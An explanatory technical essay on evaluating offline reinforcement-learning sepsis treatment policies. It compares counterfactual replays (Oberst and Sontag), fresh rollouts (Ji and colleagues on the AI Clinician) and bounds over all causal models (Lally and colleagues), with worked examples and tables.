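They examined the patients who died in the record but went home in most of their replays. These made up 10 per cent of all episodes, or about 100 patients. The replays imply that better treatment would have saved each of them, but the recorded policy was nearly optimal, so there should have been few such patients. In a real hospital nobody knows how close the doctors are to optimal, but a claim that the policy would have saved a tenth of all patients would still be surprising enough to check.

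Five replays are too few to place a patient in the table precisely. If a patient's true counterfactual chance of discharge under the SCM is 40 per cent, with death the only alternative, there is still about a 32 per cent chance that most of the five replays will end in discharge. Oberst and Sontag used five for illustration and note that more draws would give any precision an analyst wants. The table also treats a patient discharged in three of five replays the same as one discharged in all five. Ranking episodes by the average difference in reward would keep that distinction.

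The chosen cell accounts for only part of the predicted gain. A move from death to discharge is worth 2 points, so the 10 per cent of patients in that cell add about 0.2 to the average. In the repeated runs, fresh rollouts predicted a gain of 0.5. If the main experiment was typical, the remaining 0.3 came from patients whose record or replay ended in neither death nor discharge.

Sorting by the model's predictions can also miss patients whom the policy under test would harm. In the simulator, that policy scored 0.58 below the recorded policy on average. No patient can lose more than 2 points, so at least 29 per cent of patients must do worse under it. None of these patients died in the record, because those who died already had the lowest possible score. Many must have gone home under the recorded policy. If the fitted model wrongly predicts that they would also go home under the policy under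 test, they fall on the diagonal and their charts are not selected for review. Reviewers can still use the selected charts to see why the model is too optimistic.

### The patient with low glucose

One of the selected patients died in the record but went home in all five replays. Oberst and Sontag plot the replays over the recorded vital signs and treatments. In the replays, which split from the record at step 2, treatment soon stops and the patient leaves. The fitted model doesn't include glucose, so the glucose plot shows only the recorded values, which were dangerously low at steps 5, 7, 8 and 11. The policy would have stopped treating a patient who needed close attention.

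The model predicted discharge because most recorded patients whose other three signs were normal went home once treatment stopped. The recorded policy probably strengthened this pattern, since it had access to glucose and could keep treating the patients who needed it. Suppose it stopped treatment for 100 patients in one of the merged states, and 95 of them had normal glucose and went home. The fitted model would then predict a 0.95 chance of discharge for anyone in that state whose treatment stops. The policy under test has no access to glucose, so it stops treatment for everyone in that state, including patients who can't go home until their glucose recovers.

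None of the replays ended in death, even though they started from a patient who died. Diabetes lasts for the whole episode, but the fitted model has no variable for it, and its noise is independent across steps. Signs of unstable glucose early in the record therefore don't affect the model's later predictions.

The glucose readings are less decisive than they look, because all four come after step 2, when the replays had already left the recorded history, and different treatment might have changed the patient's glucose. The prediction of discharge is still unjustified, because the model made it without any information about glucose. The same uncertainty will arise whenever a doctor compares a replay with a chart. Facts from before the split, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, apply to both histories, but later measurements describe the patient under the treatment the doctors actually gave.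 A reviewer has to judge whether those measurements would have been the same under the policy.

### How much the study proves

Oberst and Sontag present the study as an illustration. They created the flaw it uncovers by hiding glucose, so they knew which variable was missing, and the simulated chart still included it. No doctor took part. A hospital reviewer would not know in advance which variable to look for, and the chart might not include it. The study shows that a replay can help reveal a real fault under favourable conditions, but it does not estimate how often a doctor would find one or reject a correct replay.

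The repeated runs also suggest that the hidden variables were not the main reason the policy failed. With no variables hidden, the policy's reward in the simulator was −0.19, compared with −0.27 when glucose and diabetes were hidden, and the ranges overlap heavily. The recorded policy scored 0.31 in both cases. Oberst and Sontag list hidden variables and small samples as possible causes and say they cannot tell how much each contributed.

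The data were thin. A thousand episodes of at most 20 steps contain at most 20,000 transitions. With no variables hidden, the model has 1,440 states and eight actions, so it must estimate 11,520 lists of probabilities from fewer than two transitions each on average. Most of those transitions follow the recorded policy's preferred action. Only about 1,000 come from its random choices, which are the main evidence about what other actions do. If one patient received an unusual treatment and improved, the model may treat the improvement as certain. Adding glucose would fix the error that the replay exposed, but it would also multiply the number of states by five and worsen the shortage of data.

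A reviewer who found the glucose error and stopped there might therefore have approved a policy almost as harmful as the first. Small samples are also harder to spot in a replay than a missing vital sign, because a chart can show that a patient's glucose was low but not that the model's prediction rests on one earlier patient. To see that, an analyst would have to print the number of recorded cases next to each step.

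The results also depend on the choice of the Gumbel-max model. Another SCM with the same transition probabilities could put different patients in the cell that Oberst and Sontag examined, and they call for research on how sensitive replays are to this choice. The glucose error depends on it less. If the dynamics model gives discharge a probability of 0.95 after treatment stops, every compatible SCM must produce discharge for 95 per cent of the noise values at that step. With any of them, many replays will therefore include discharges that the hidden glucose level should have prevented.

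### Later uses of replays

*Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (2020), which adapts a treatment policy to a setting with little data of its own, comes closest to repeating the original procedure. It sorts replays by outcome for several competing policies, and plots replays of individual patients under the proposed policy next to replays under a policy learned without transfer. It presents the replayed outcomes as evidence that carrying a policy over unchanged is unreliable, and that the proposed adjustments shift results towards discharge. The second conclusion needs caution because replays of a harmful policy in the sepsis study ended in discharge too often, so frequent discharges in replays are weak evidence that a policy is good.

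Other researchers use alternative histories to explain a policy or find its faults. *ACTER* (2024) starts from a failure, such as a crash by a self-driving car, and searches for a different sequence of actions in the steps just before it that would have avoided the failure. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a large language model to answer an operator's questions about a learned controller, such as what would have happened if a pump's voltage had been 2.5 for a certain period. When a question calls for a whole new policy, the language model writes code for it. The code sometimes implements the wrong policy, so the system checks it and allows up to ten attempts. Both methods replace the learned policy's actions with new ones, whereas Oberst and Sontag replace doctors' actions with those of the learned policy.

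Much of the later work on replays looks for better actions instead of testing a fixed policy. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* does this in a grid world, an epidemic model and a sepsis model, starting each time from an episode recorded under a deliberately poor policy. Lally and colleagues start from a simulated sepsis episode that ends in catastrophe and limit how many treatments can be changed. They plot 200 replays for each limit, using the least favourable causal model that fits the transition probabilities. With no changes allowed, the patient deteriorates exactly as recorded. As the limit rises, more replays return to normal vital signs. Recoveries are easier to believe in these studies than in the original one because the recorded treatment left obvious room for improvement.

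*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) also tests the effect of hidden diabetes. It removes the diabetes variable from Oberst and Sontag's simulator and compares counterfactual values with and without an allowance for its absence. Without the allowance, the values are inaccurate, especially for diabetic patients. The full allowance works well for diabetic patients but underestimates the improvement for the others. These results support the 2019 study's explanation, but they come from the same simulator.

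Some replays use records of real patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for up to three changes to treatment that would have helped people who received cognitive behavioural therapy. For most of the patients they plot, every replay ended at least as well as the recorded treatment, but the average improvement was fairly small. The helpful changes usually came near the beginning or end of treatment. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023) searches for better treatment sequences for 15,992 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. It represents a patient's state with 13 features, four of which, such as demographic details, keep their recorded values in every replay.

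In his thesis, Oberst applied replays to two synthetic problems and then to the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis that was learned from real intensive-care records and published by Komorowski and colleagues in 2018. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) later examined the same policy in *Trajectory Inspection*, but compared patients' charts with fresh rollouts instead of replays. They considered this method simpler to apply because it needs no causal assumptions beyond the fitted model.

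## The case for fresh rollouts

Oberst and Sontag also co-wrote *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji et al.), which compares patients' charts with fresh rollouts. If doctors can find the same faults this way, inferring the noise is extra work that requires an untestable assumption.

### What the inferred noise adds

Unlike a replay, a fresh rollout doesn't depend on the choice of SCM. Analysts can check a transition model against records. If the model gives a 0.3 chance of discharge after a certain dose, they can count how many other patients went home after that dose. But they can't use records to tell whether a Gumbel-max model is a better choice than another SCM with the same probabilities. So when a doctor rightly rejects a replay, the developers have to consider the transition model, the policy and the SCM as possible causes, and no data can rule out the SCM.

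Oberst and Sontag objected that a fresh rollout may leave out the real patient's bad luck, such as a drug reaction. An analyst can avoid much of this by starting the rollout at the step where the policy first disagrees with the doctors. By then the reaction has already happened, and the starting state includes its effects if the model records them. Both methods then use the same history before the disagreement and differ only in the noise after it.

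Fresh rollouts also work with more kinds of model. Ji and colleagues point out that their method needs only the ability to simulate, so it extends to neural networks and models with hidden variables. A replay requires a way to infer the noise that could have produced each recorded outcome, and developers may have to build this separately for each kind of model.

Ji and colleagues tested whether fresh rollouts expose faults in practice, using real patients' records and a policy that had already attracted wide attention.

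### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, the sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system analysed the records of 96,000 patients in US intensive care units. IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* reported at the time that the researchers had not tried it on real patients.

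Ji and colleagues rebuilt the policy from the published code, using 20,090 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III. The code represents a patient with 47 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment. It groups these descriptions into 750 clusters, which serve as the states. Two more states mark the end of an episode, one for patients alive after 90 days (reward +100) and one for those who died (reward −100).

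Each step lasts four hours and there are 25 actions, as in Gottesman and colleagues' study. Each action combines the total fluid given in a step with the highest vasopressor dose. An episode has at most 20 steps, from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it. The code ignores any action that doctors took fewer than five times in a given state.

Later research has kept much of this design. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 studies, ten of which use only four-hour steps. They trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same group of patients, and the one- and two-hour policies gave the best and most stable results overall. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) still uses four-hour steps, 25 actions and a single reward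 at the end.

How policies learn has changed more. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model trained on doctors' decisions proposes doses from the same kind of 25-action grid, and a second model picks the one with the highest estimated long-term value. According to the paper, maximising value alone pushes the policy towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records.

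The most prominent recent medical study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), covers the narrower question of when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor, norepinephrine. The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients and tested it on the records of 10,217 others. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of them, while doctors started it in 31 per cent. The odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule. This result lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted all parts of the reward equally, and they say that bedside use requires randomised trials. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*,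 that the study doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

The AI Clinician has moved to hospital wards, but only for observation. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a study in four British intensive care units, where the software runs in real time while researchers record the doses doctors choose. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists another study with 64 participants, including senior doctors who assess the system.

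Researchers who cannot test a policy on patients still rely on records and simulation. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports, among other measures, how often its policy agrees with the doctors. *Offline Deep Q∗ Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates a policy's average reward from 50 fresh, independent rollouts that start from the first states of patients held out of training. Ji and colleagues' contribution was to examine such rollouts individually.

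### Two patients

They used two rules to choose cases, and one was meant to find surprisingly aggressive treatment. For this rule, they found the 15 states where doctors had taken the policy's recommended action at most 1 per cent of the time. They then picked a state where the policy recommended far more of both drugs than the doctors' most common choice.

Patients in this state were mostly well, with measurements near normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The state occurred 632 times in the training data. The doctors' most common choice, made 161 times, was 30 millilitres of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute, a choice doctors made 6 times.

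The other rule is to look for surprisingly good outcomes. Ji and colleagues simulated five rollouts for each patient in a separate test set, starting from the patient's first state. They averaged the difference between simulated and actual reward over all patients with the same first state, then looked at the states with the largest average differences. For the state they chose, the recorded outcome was death within 90 days, but every rollout ended in survival.

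For one patient from each state, they read all the clinical notes alongside five rollouts. The patient with the surprisingly aggressive treatment was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, a scan showed signs of fluid in her lungs. By 20 hours, her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both fluids and vasopressors, and she later went home in good condition. In the rollouts, which start at 20 hours, the policy restarts both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have put more fluid into her lungs.

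The rollouts also contain events that make little medical sense. In two of the five, the patient leaves intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most she leaves while still on the drugs. Doctors would normally wean a patient off vasopressors and watch her for a while first. The real patient's blood pressure rose soon after an earlier dose, as expected, since vasopressors act within about half an hour. In the rollouts, it barely changes at the step after a dose. In one rollout, the patient receives about five times the recommended dose of 0.13, and her blood pressure doesn't rise until about eight hours later.

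The other patient was a man who had collapsed. Doctors drained more than a litre of fluid from around his lung and found a large tumour that proved to be stage IIIA lung cancer. He improved at first, but 12 days after the recorded episode ended, he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. In all five rollouts, he is alive after 90 days. Two rollouts end after four hours and another after 12, although an average stay in intensive care lasts 3.3 days. In the rollouts, the policy gives him small amounts of fluid and vasopressor, which would not have treated the cancer.

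His case also shows a problem with the outcome. Once doctors and families choose comfort over survival, doctors may withdraw vasopressors from a dying patient, and the records can then make withdrawal look like a cause of death. To exclude such patients, Komorowski and colleagues' code removes those who had received vasopressors, had stopped them by the end of data collection, and died within the next 24 hours. The man with lung cancer lived too long for this rule to remove him. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) finds that the usual measure of prediction error fails to detect policies that copy this pattern of withdrawal, and notes that the records have no label for a patient's goals of care.

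Ji and colleagues accept that two cases do not prove anything is fundamentally wrong with the model. They used the cases to decide what to measure in the full dataset.

### Stays that ended too soon

Both patients' rollouts ended after a single step, possibly because the policy under test chose treatments that the transition model links to quick discharge. To check, Ji and colleagues reran the simulation with the recorded policy, which chose each action in a given state as often as doctors had.

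The simulated stays differ in length from the recorded ones, even though the transition model and the recorded policy both come from the training data. The recorded lengths roughly follow a bell shape, with a large group of episodes cut off at step 20. The simulated stays include far more short ones, and their number falls steadily as length increases. The policy under test was not used in these rollouts, so the early endings must come from an error in the fitted model.

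Ji and colleagues traced it to the way the code prepares the data. If a patient was still in intensive care at step 20, the code cut the episode there and added a move to one of the two end states, depending on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. In the data, this looks the same as leaving intensive care at step 20. The transition model doesn't account for how long a patient has been there, so it spreads these endings over the whole stay instead of confining them to the last step.

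Suppose, as an extreme invented case, that every patient stays in one state throughout and is still critically ill at step 20. Each record then contains 19 moves back to the same state and one move to an end state, so the model estimates a 1 in 20 chance of ending at every step. About 23 per cent of rollouts would end within the first five steps, or 20 hours, even though no patient's record ended that early. Ji and colleagues confirmed this pattern in the real data, where the model overestimated the chance of ending at the steps before the twentieth.

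The average length would not have given the error away. In the invented case, rollouts without a limit on length last 20 steps on average, exactly as in the records. Ji and colleagues remark that a follow-up paper on the AI Clinician had checked only average lengths. For any model fitted by counting, this check is bound to succeed. Let N(s) be the average number of times an episode visits state s, N₀(s) the fraction of episodes that start there, and P(s′ | s) the probability of moving from s to s′ under the recorded policy. In the rollouts,

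N(s′) = N₀(s′) + Σ N(s) P(s′ | s),

where the sum runs over all states s. The records satisfy the same equation, because every recorded visit to s′ is either the start of an episode or an arrival from some state s, and P(s′ | s) is simply the fraction of departures from s that went to s′. The equation has only one solution, so the rollouts must visit each state as often as the recorded patients did. Their average length and survival rate then match the records too, even if the model leaves out something as important as a cancer diagnosis. Small differences can arise from dropping rare actions or limiting the length of a rollout.

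Rollouts under the recorded policy are therefore informative only when an analyst looks beyond averages, for example at the spread of lengths or the order of events. Replays cannot provide this check because they only reproduce the record when they use the doctors' own actions.

### Doses that few patients received

The check can miss errors in the model's predictions for actions that doctors seldom took, because rollouts under the recorded policy seldom use those actions. In the surgical patient's state, such rollouts would choose the recommended dose about once in a hundred visits. The model's transition probabilities for that dose could be badly wrong and the overall results would hardly change, even though the policy under test chooses that dose every time.

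Ji and colleagues looked at how much data supported the recommendation. All 6 patients who received the recommended treatment in that state survived, as did 148 of the 161 (92 per cent) who received the most common treatment. The fitted model therefore rates the rare treatment higher. But if the two treatments were equally good, all 6 patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time. With three equally good rare treatments, each given to 6 patients, the chance that at least one had no deaths would be about 94 per cent. Because the policy maximises estimated value, it tends to choose rare treatments that did well by luck.

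The surgical patient's state was not unusual. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended action. On average, doctors chose that action 6.4 times per state and their most common action 154.5 times. Their most common action involved no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87, with a dose in the upper half of the range in 49 of those. These states account for 26.2 per cent of all transitions in the training data, so the problem affects a large part of the policy.

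The other oddity in the surgical patient's rollouts was that the patient was discharged while still on vasopressors. Ji and colleagues counted how often this happened in episodes that ended in survival.

| Episodes ending in 90-day survival | Any vasopressor at the end | Large dose at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes ending in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Training episodes cut off at step 20 | 10.3% | 5.6% |
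| Rollouts under the policy under test | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The coding of the data again explains part of this. The action records the highest dose in a four-hour period, so a patient who needed a vasopressor briefly at the start and was stable by the end counts as receiving it throughout. If that patient leaves at the end of the period, they appear to have gone home on the drug. Episodes cut off at step 20 add more cases, because some of those patients were still on vasopressors and had not left.

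These records alone cannot explain the 52.8 per cent figure. By the same counting argument, rollouts under the recorded policy would end on vasopressors about as often as the training episodes did, which is at most about 10 per cent of the time. The rest of the increase comes from the policy under test. It gives vasopressors to many patients whom doctors would not have treated, and the model predicts good outcomes for some of those choices from little evidence. Limiting how far the policy may depart from the doctors, as Ji and colleagues suggest, would help with this, but it would not prevent the early endings, which occur even under the doctors' own policy.

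Rollouts can also test more directly for the effects of a small sample if an analyst fits a second model to other patients. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) fitted one simulator to 80 per cent of their records and another to the rest. They then learned a policy in the first simulator, where 99.8 per cent of patients survived for 90 days under it. In the second, 88.8 per cent survived under the learned policy and 85.4 per cent under the doctors' policy. When the researchers counted survival after 28 days instead, the learned policy did worse than the doctors' in the second simulator, with 87.1 per cent surviving against 89.6.

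An early version of Böck and colleagues' policy also kept returning simulated patients to the same states without their ever recovering or dying. They link this to poor grouping of patients into states and to differences between the two simulators, and they avoided it by making the policy sometimes choose its second or third preference. Anyone who reads a few rollouts would notice such a loop and see that it is wrong, without needing an SCM. But a second simulator won't expose an error that both simulators share, such as leaving out the same variable or cutting episodes off in the same way.

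### Luck and the individual patient

The main objection to fresh rollouts is that luck after the rollout begins can mislead the analyst. Suppose the model is perfectly accurate, and the policy replaces the doctors' drug with another that has the same 90 per cent survival rate. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die in the records. If an analyst simulates five fresh rollouts for each patient who died, all five will end in survival for about 59 of them. The policy would appear to have saved these patients, and the model would appear far too optimistic. Doctors would then waste time reviewing their charts, even though the model is accurate and the policy is no better than the doctors.

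More rollouts would not solve this. With a thousand per patient, the analyst would learn that the survival rate is 90 per cent, but would still be comparing that rate with a single patient's death. A Gumbel-max replay would flag none of the 100, because the two drugs have identical probabilities. The same noise therefore always gives the same outcome, and every patient who died in the record dies again.

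This advantage depends on the choice of SCM. If the two drugs save different people, some of the 100 would have lived on the other drug, and the replay fails to show this. A supporter of fresh rollouts can object that the replay removes luck only by assuming how much of it the two treatments share. A supporter of replays can reply with Bodik's evidence that a patient's outcomes under two treatments are usually positively correlated.

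Ji and colleagues' selection rule reduces the problem by averaging over everyone with the same first state. Luck largely cancels out when many patients share a state, but the rule selects the largest differences, which are likely to come from states with few patients. The man with lung cancer may have been such a case. His rollouts could even have accurately described patients with similar measurements, most of whom did not have cancer. The review of his chart shows that the model's state left out the fact that decided his outcome, but it doesn't show that the model's survival rate for that state was wrong.

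Luck matters much less for the surgical patient, because the objection to her rollouts did not depend on whether she fared better or worse than in reality. However lucky a recovering patient with normal blood pressure might be, it would not be sensible to restart her vasopressors and discharge her on them four hours later. One such rollout might be a rare event that the model is right to allow, but a rate of 52.8 per cent across the whole test set is too high for that explanation. Fresh rollouts were enough to reveal faults like these, which a doctor can recognise without asking what would have happened to a particular patient. Ji and colleagues did not run replays of the same patients, so their study does not show whether replays would have revealed more.

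Some medical researchers still call fresh rollouts counterfactual. In *Beyond static risk scores*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a clinical world model, a neural network that simulates how a patient's condition changes under different treatments before surgery. The model represents the condition in two parts, one determined by the patient's history and one random. During training, it draws the random part from a distribution that depends on the patient's measurements at that moment. For the rollouts that the paper calls counterfactual, it uses a distribution that doesn't depend on those measurements, because a simulated future has none. The model runs 50 of these rollouts from the patient's current state for each treatment plan, which takes about three seconds per patient in total.

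Such rollouts suit a doctor planning an operation, because nothing has happened yet from which to infer any noise. Li and colleagues say that ranking treatments this way does not identify the one that would cause the best outcome. For patients who did well, the model's suggestions matched the doctors' decisions 76.2 per cent of the time, but they state that this figure does not estimate clinical benefit.

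Their program also withholds any suggestion whose simulated states are too far from those in the training data. In a test on records from other hospitals, 95 per cent of rollouts passed this filter. The filter protects doctors seeking advice, but a developer looking for faults in the model should read the rejected 5 per cent first.

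## The case for bounds over all causal models

Fresh rollouts avoid the choice of SCM, but they can't show what would have happened to a particular patient. To estimate that without choosing a single SCM, other researchers calculate the lowest and highest values possible under any SCM compatible with the transition model. They accept a conclusion only if it holds over the whole range.

For the patient who did not improve under treatment A, the two rules for B gave chances of improvement of 0.4 and 1. If a court asked whether B would more likely than not have helped, an analyst using the first rule would answer no, and an analyst using the second would answer yes. A doctor reviewing a replay can't see this disagreement, because the replay shows one definite history without marking which parts come from the records and which from the analyst's choice of f.

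Haugh and Singal similarly criticize studies that assume counterfactual stability but use only the Gumbel-max model. They argue that an analyst should consider every SCM with that property and report the range of answers.

### A table for every kind of luck

To search over all SCMs, an analyst needs a way to list them, but the noise U could be a number, a genome or anything else. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, prove that a finite list of noise values is enough if the observed variables have finitely many values. If two noise values lead to the same next state for every state-action pair, replacing one with the other changes no counterfactual outcome, so the analyst can merge them. That leaves one noise value for each possible lookup table from state-action pairs to next states. An SCM in this form is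 a *canonical SCM*, and the probabilities of the tables specify it completely.

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl had used the same reduction in 1994 for one causal diagram with three yes-or-no variables, where 16 types of hidden cause are enough. Zhang and colleagues extended it to every causal diagram and every counterfactual question.

With one decision, two treatments and two results, there are only four tables. A patient improves under both treatments, under neither, only under A or only under B. Write θ for the probability of each. The transition model requires

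θ(both) + θ(only A) = 0.5 and θ(both) + θ(only B) = 0.7,

and the four must add up to 1. A patient who did not improve under A has either the "neither" table or the "only B" table, so the chance of improvement under B is θ(only B) / 0.5. Since 0.5 and 0.7 add up to 1.2, at least 0.2 of patients must improve under both treatments, and at most 0.5 can. So θ(only B) lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the answer lies between 0.4 and 1. The two rules for B are the two ends of this range.

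This is a small *linear programme*, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. In general, the sum is the total probability of all tables that contain both the recorded transition and the counterfactual one, divided by the probability of the recorded transition. The constraints require the tables' probabilities to reproduce the transition model for every state and action.

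The programme quickly becomes too large to solve as the number of states and actions grows. With n states and m actions, there are n^(nm) tables, each with an unknown probability. Ten states and two actions give 10²⁰ tables. For the ICU-Sepsis model, the number of tables has more than 51,000 digits. If hidden causes affect several variables at once, the programme can become polynomial instead of linear. Zhang and colleagues note that solving it exactly may then take exponential time, so they also offer an approximate method based on random sampling.

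### Bounds from a formula

Lally and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that computing the bounds for a Markov decision process without hidden common causes doesn't require the large programme. Each bound depends on only two lists of probabilities, one for the recorded state and action and one for the counterfactual state and action.

The proof adds state-action pairs one at a time. Suppose an analyst has tables that cover some of the pairs and have the right probabilities. To add another pair, the analyst splits each table into copies that differ only in the new entry, and divides the table's probability among the copies so that the new entries have the right totals. The earlier totals don't change, so the other pairs never restrict the answer, and the programme reduces to a single grid like the four-by-four one in the earlier example.

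Let the recorded outcome i have probability p_i under the recorded action, and let outcome j have probability p′_j under the alternative. The noise values that produce both can't have a total probability above the smaller of the two. The total must also be at least p_i + p′_j − 1, because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 have to overlap. Dividing by p_i gives

lower bound = max(0, (p_i + p′_j − 1) / p_i),

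upper bound = min(1, p′_j / p_i).

The bounds from these formulas can be very uninformative. Whenever p′_j is between p_i and 1 − p_i, the range is 0 to 1. In the four-outcome example, the recorded outcome 2 had probability 0.25, and outcome 4 has probability 0.5 under the alternative action. The counterfactual probability of outcome 4 could therefore be anything from 0 to 1, as the different orderings of the outcomes suggested. Outcomes 2 and 3 have the same range.

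### Two assumptions that narrow the range

Lally and colleagues narrow the bounds with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, which isn't enough by itself to narrow the range for outcome 4. The other is their own, *counterfactual monotonicity*, and has two parts:

- The counterfactual probability of the recorded outcome i is at least p′_i.
- If another outcome j was possible under the recorded action, its counterfactual probability is at most p′_j.

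Under this assumption, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the alternative history, and observing that a possible outcome didn't occur can't make it more likely. The older monotonicity assumption in epidemiology instead ranks treatments and results from worse to better.

The monotonicity assumption addresses the odd result described earlier, in which the Gumbel-max model raised the probability of state 2 from 0.6 to 0.65. States 0 and 2 had both been possible but had not occurred, so the assumption caps their probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6. These caps add up to 1, so both states must have exactly those probabilities. The range for state 2 shrinks from 0–1 to the single value 0.6, which excludes the Gumbel-max model's 0.65.

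With both assumptions, the upper bounds are as follows, provided that the two actions have at least one possible outcome in common.

| Outcome j | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| The recorded outcome i | min(1, p′_i / p_i) |
| An outcome that stability excludes | 0 |
| Any other outcome that was possible under the recorded action | p′_j |
| An outcome that was impossible under the recorded action | min(1 − p′_i, p′_j / p_i) |

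An outcome's lower bound is the probability that remains when all the other outcomes are at their upper bounds. It can't be below 0 or, for the recorded outcome, below p′_i. If the actions have no possible outcome in common, neither assumption has any effect and the earlier formulas apply.

In the four-outcome example, monotonicity caps the probability of outcome 4 at 0.5. Stability excludes outcomes 1 and 3, so outcome 2 must have a probability of at least 0.5.

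| Outcome | No assumptions | Stability only | Both assumptions | Gumbel-max model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.23 |

These intervals are sometimes wider than the assumptions require, because Lally and colleagues apply the assumptions only to the recorded outcome. For the patient who failed to improve under A, their formulas give a range of 0.4 to 0.7 for the probability of improvement under B. But stability also implies that no patient who improved under A could have failed under B. Including this constraint narrows the range to exactly 0.4.

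### From one step to a whole episode

An analyst can compute these intervals for every step of a recorded episode and work backwards to a range for the total reward. The lowest average reward for a policy π satisfies

V_t(s) = R(s, π(s)) + the minimum of Σ q(s′) V_(t+1)(s′),

where R is the reward for the step and the minimum is over all probabilities q inside the intervals. To find it, the analyst gives every next state its lower bound and assigns the remaining probability to the worst states first. Taking the maximum instead gives the highest average reward.

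Lally and colleagues mainly use a version that also picks the action with the best worst case at each step. In five test environments, they recorded 100 episodes under a random policy. For each episode, they compared the worst-case scores of this cautious policy and the best policy according to the Gumbel-max model. In the sepsis simulator, which they gave a wider scale of rewards, the cautious policy averaged 1,660 and the Gumbel-max policy −85. The cautious policy was certain to score higher because they had chosen it to maximise the worst-case score, but the size of the gap shows how much a plan can depend on the choice of SCM.

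The Gumbel-max policy can outperform the policy based on the bounds when the causal model isn't the worst possible one. Lally and colleagues sampled 200 counterfactual models from within the bounds for one sepsis episode that ended in catastrophe, and the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, though neither policy reliably improved on the recorded episode.

### When the probabilities are uncertain too

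The 2025 bounds assume known transition probabilities, but analysts normally estimate them from records. In their October 2026 extension, Lally and colleagues replace each probability with an interval, which turns the transition model into an *interval Markov decision process*.

They use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the range of probabilities reasonably consistent with a count. If all five patients who received a treatment survived, the 95 per cent interval for survival runs from 0.48 to 1. The intervals for an entire model have to be wider, because every one of them must contain its true probability at once. If a model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the analyst wants 90 per cent confidence in the whole set, the lower end of the interval for those five patients drops to 0.14.

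The counterfactual bounds then have to hold for every SCM that fits some set of probabilities within the intervals. Suppose each nonzero probability in the four-outcome example could be 0.05 higher or lower. Outcome 4's upper bound rises only from 0.5 to 0.55, but outcome 3 becomes possible again, with an upper bound of 0.3. Stability had excluded it because the alternative action lowered its probability from 0.3 to 0.25, and a drop that small might now be a sampling error. The lower bound for outcome 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

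If the original intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, the counterfactual intervals contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least the same confidence, as long as the two assumptions hold. One of the lower-bound formulas sometimes gives a lower value than necessary. An exact calculation changed the bounds for at most 4.4 per cent of the transitions in any environment, and for sepsis it took about ten times as long.

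### The fewest changes that would have been enough

Lally and colleagues use these intervals to study why an episode went badly. For a recorded episode that earned less than some target reward, a *minimal robust intervention* is a policy that changes as few of the recorded actions as possible and still reaches the target on average, whichever SCM and probabilities within the intervals are correct.

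To find one, the program keeps track of k, the number of changes still allowed:

V(s, t, k) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + the minimum of Σ q(s′) V(s′, t+1, k′) ].

Here k′ is k if a is the action recorded at step t, and k − 1 otherwise. When k reaches 0, only the recorded actions are allowed. The program raises the starting k from 0 until the worst-case average reaches the target. Applied in reverse to a successful episode, the same method finds the fewest changes that would have ruined the result.

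The experiments used episodes from a deliberately flawed policy, which half the time took a random action instead of the best one. GridWorld and Frozen Lake are four-by-four grids with a goal that adds 100 points and hazards that subtract 100. In the two versions of GridWorld, the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9 or 0.4 and otherwise goes in a random direction. In Aircraft, the agent changes altitude to avoid another plane. Lally and colleagues estimated the intervals from 100,000 simulated episodes per environment, then computed policies for 100 recorded episodes. They used the Gumbel-max model with the same uncertain probabilities as a baseline. The table gives the average worst-case reward, measured with the true transition probabilities.

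| Environment | Bounds, true probabilities known | Bounds, probabilities estimated | Gumbel-max, probabilities estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld (0.9) | 283 | 283 | 227 |
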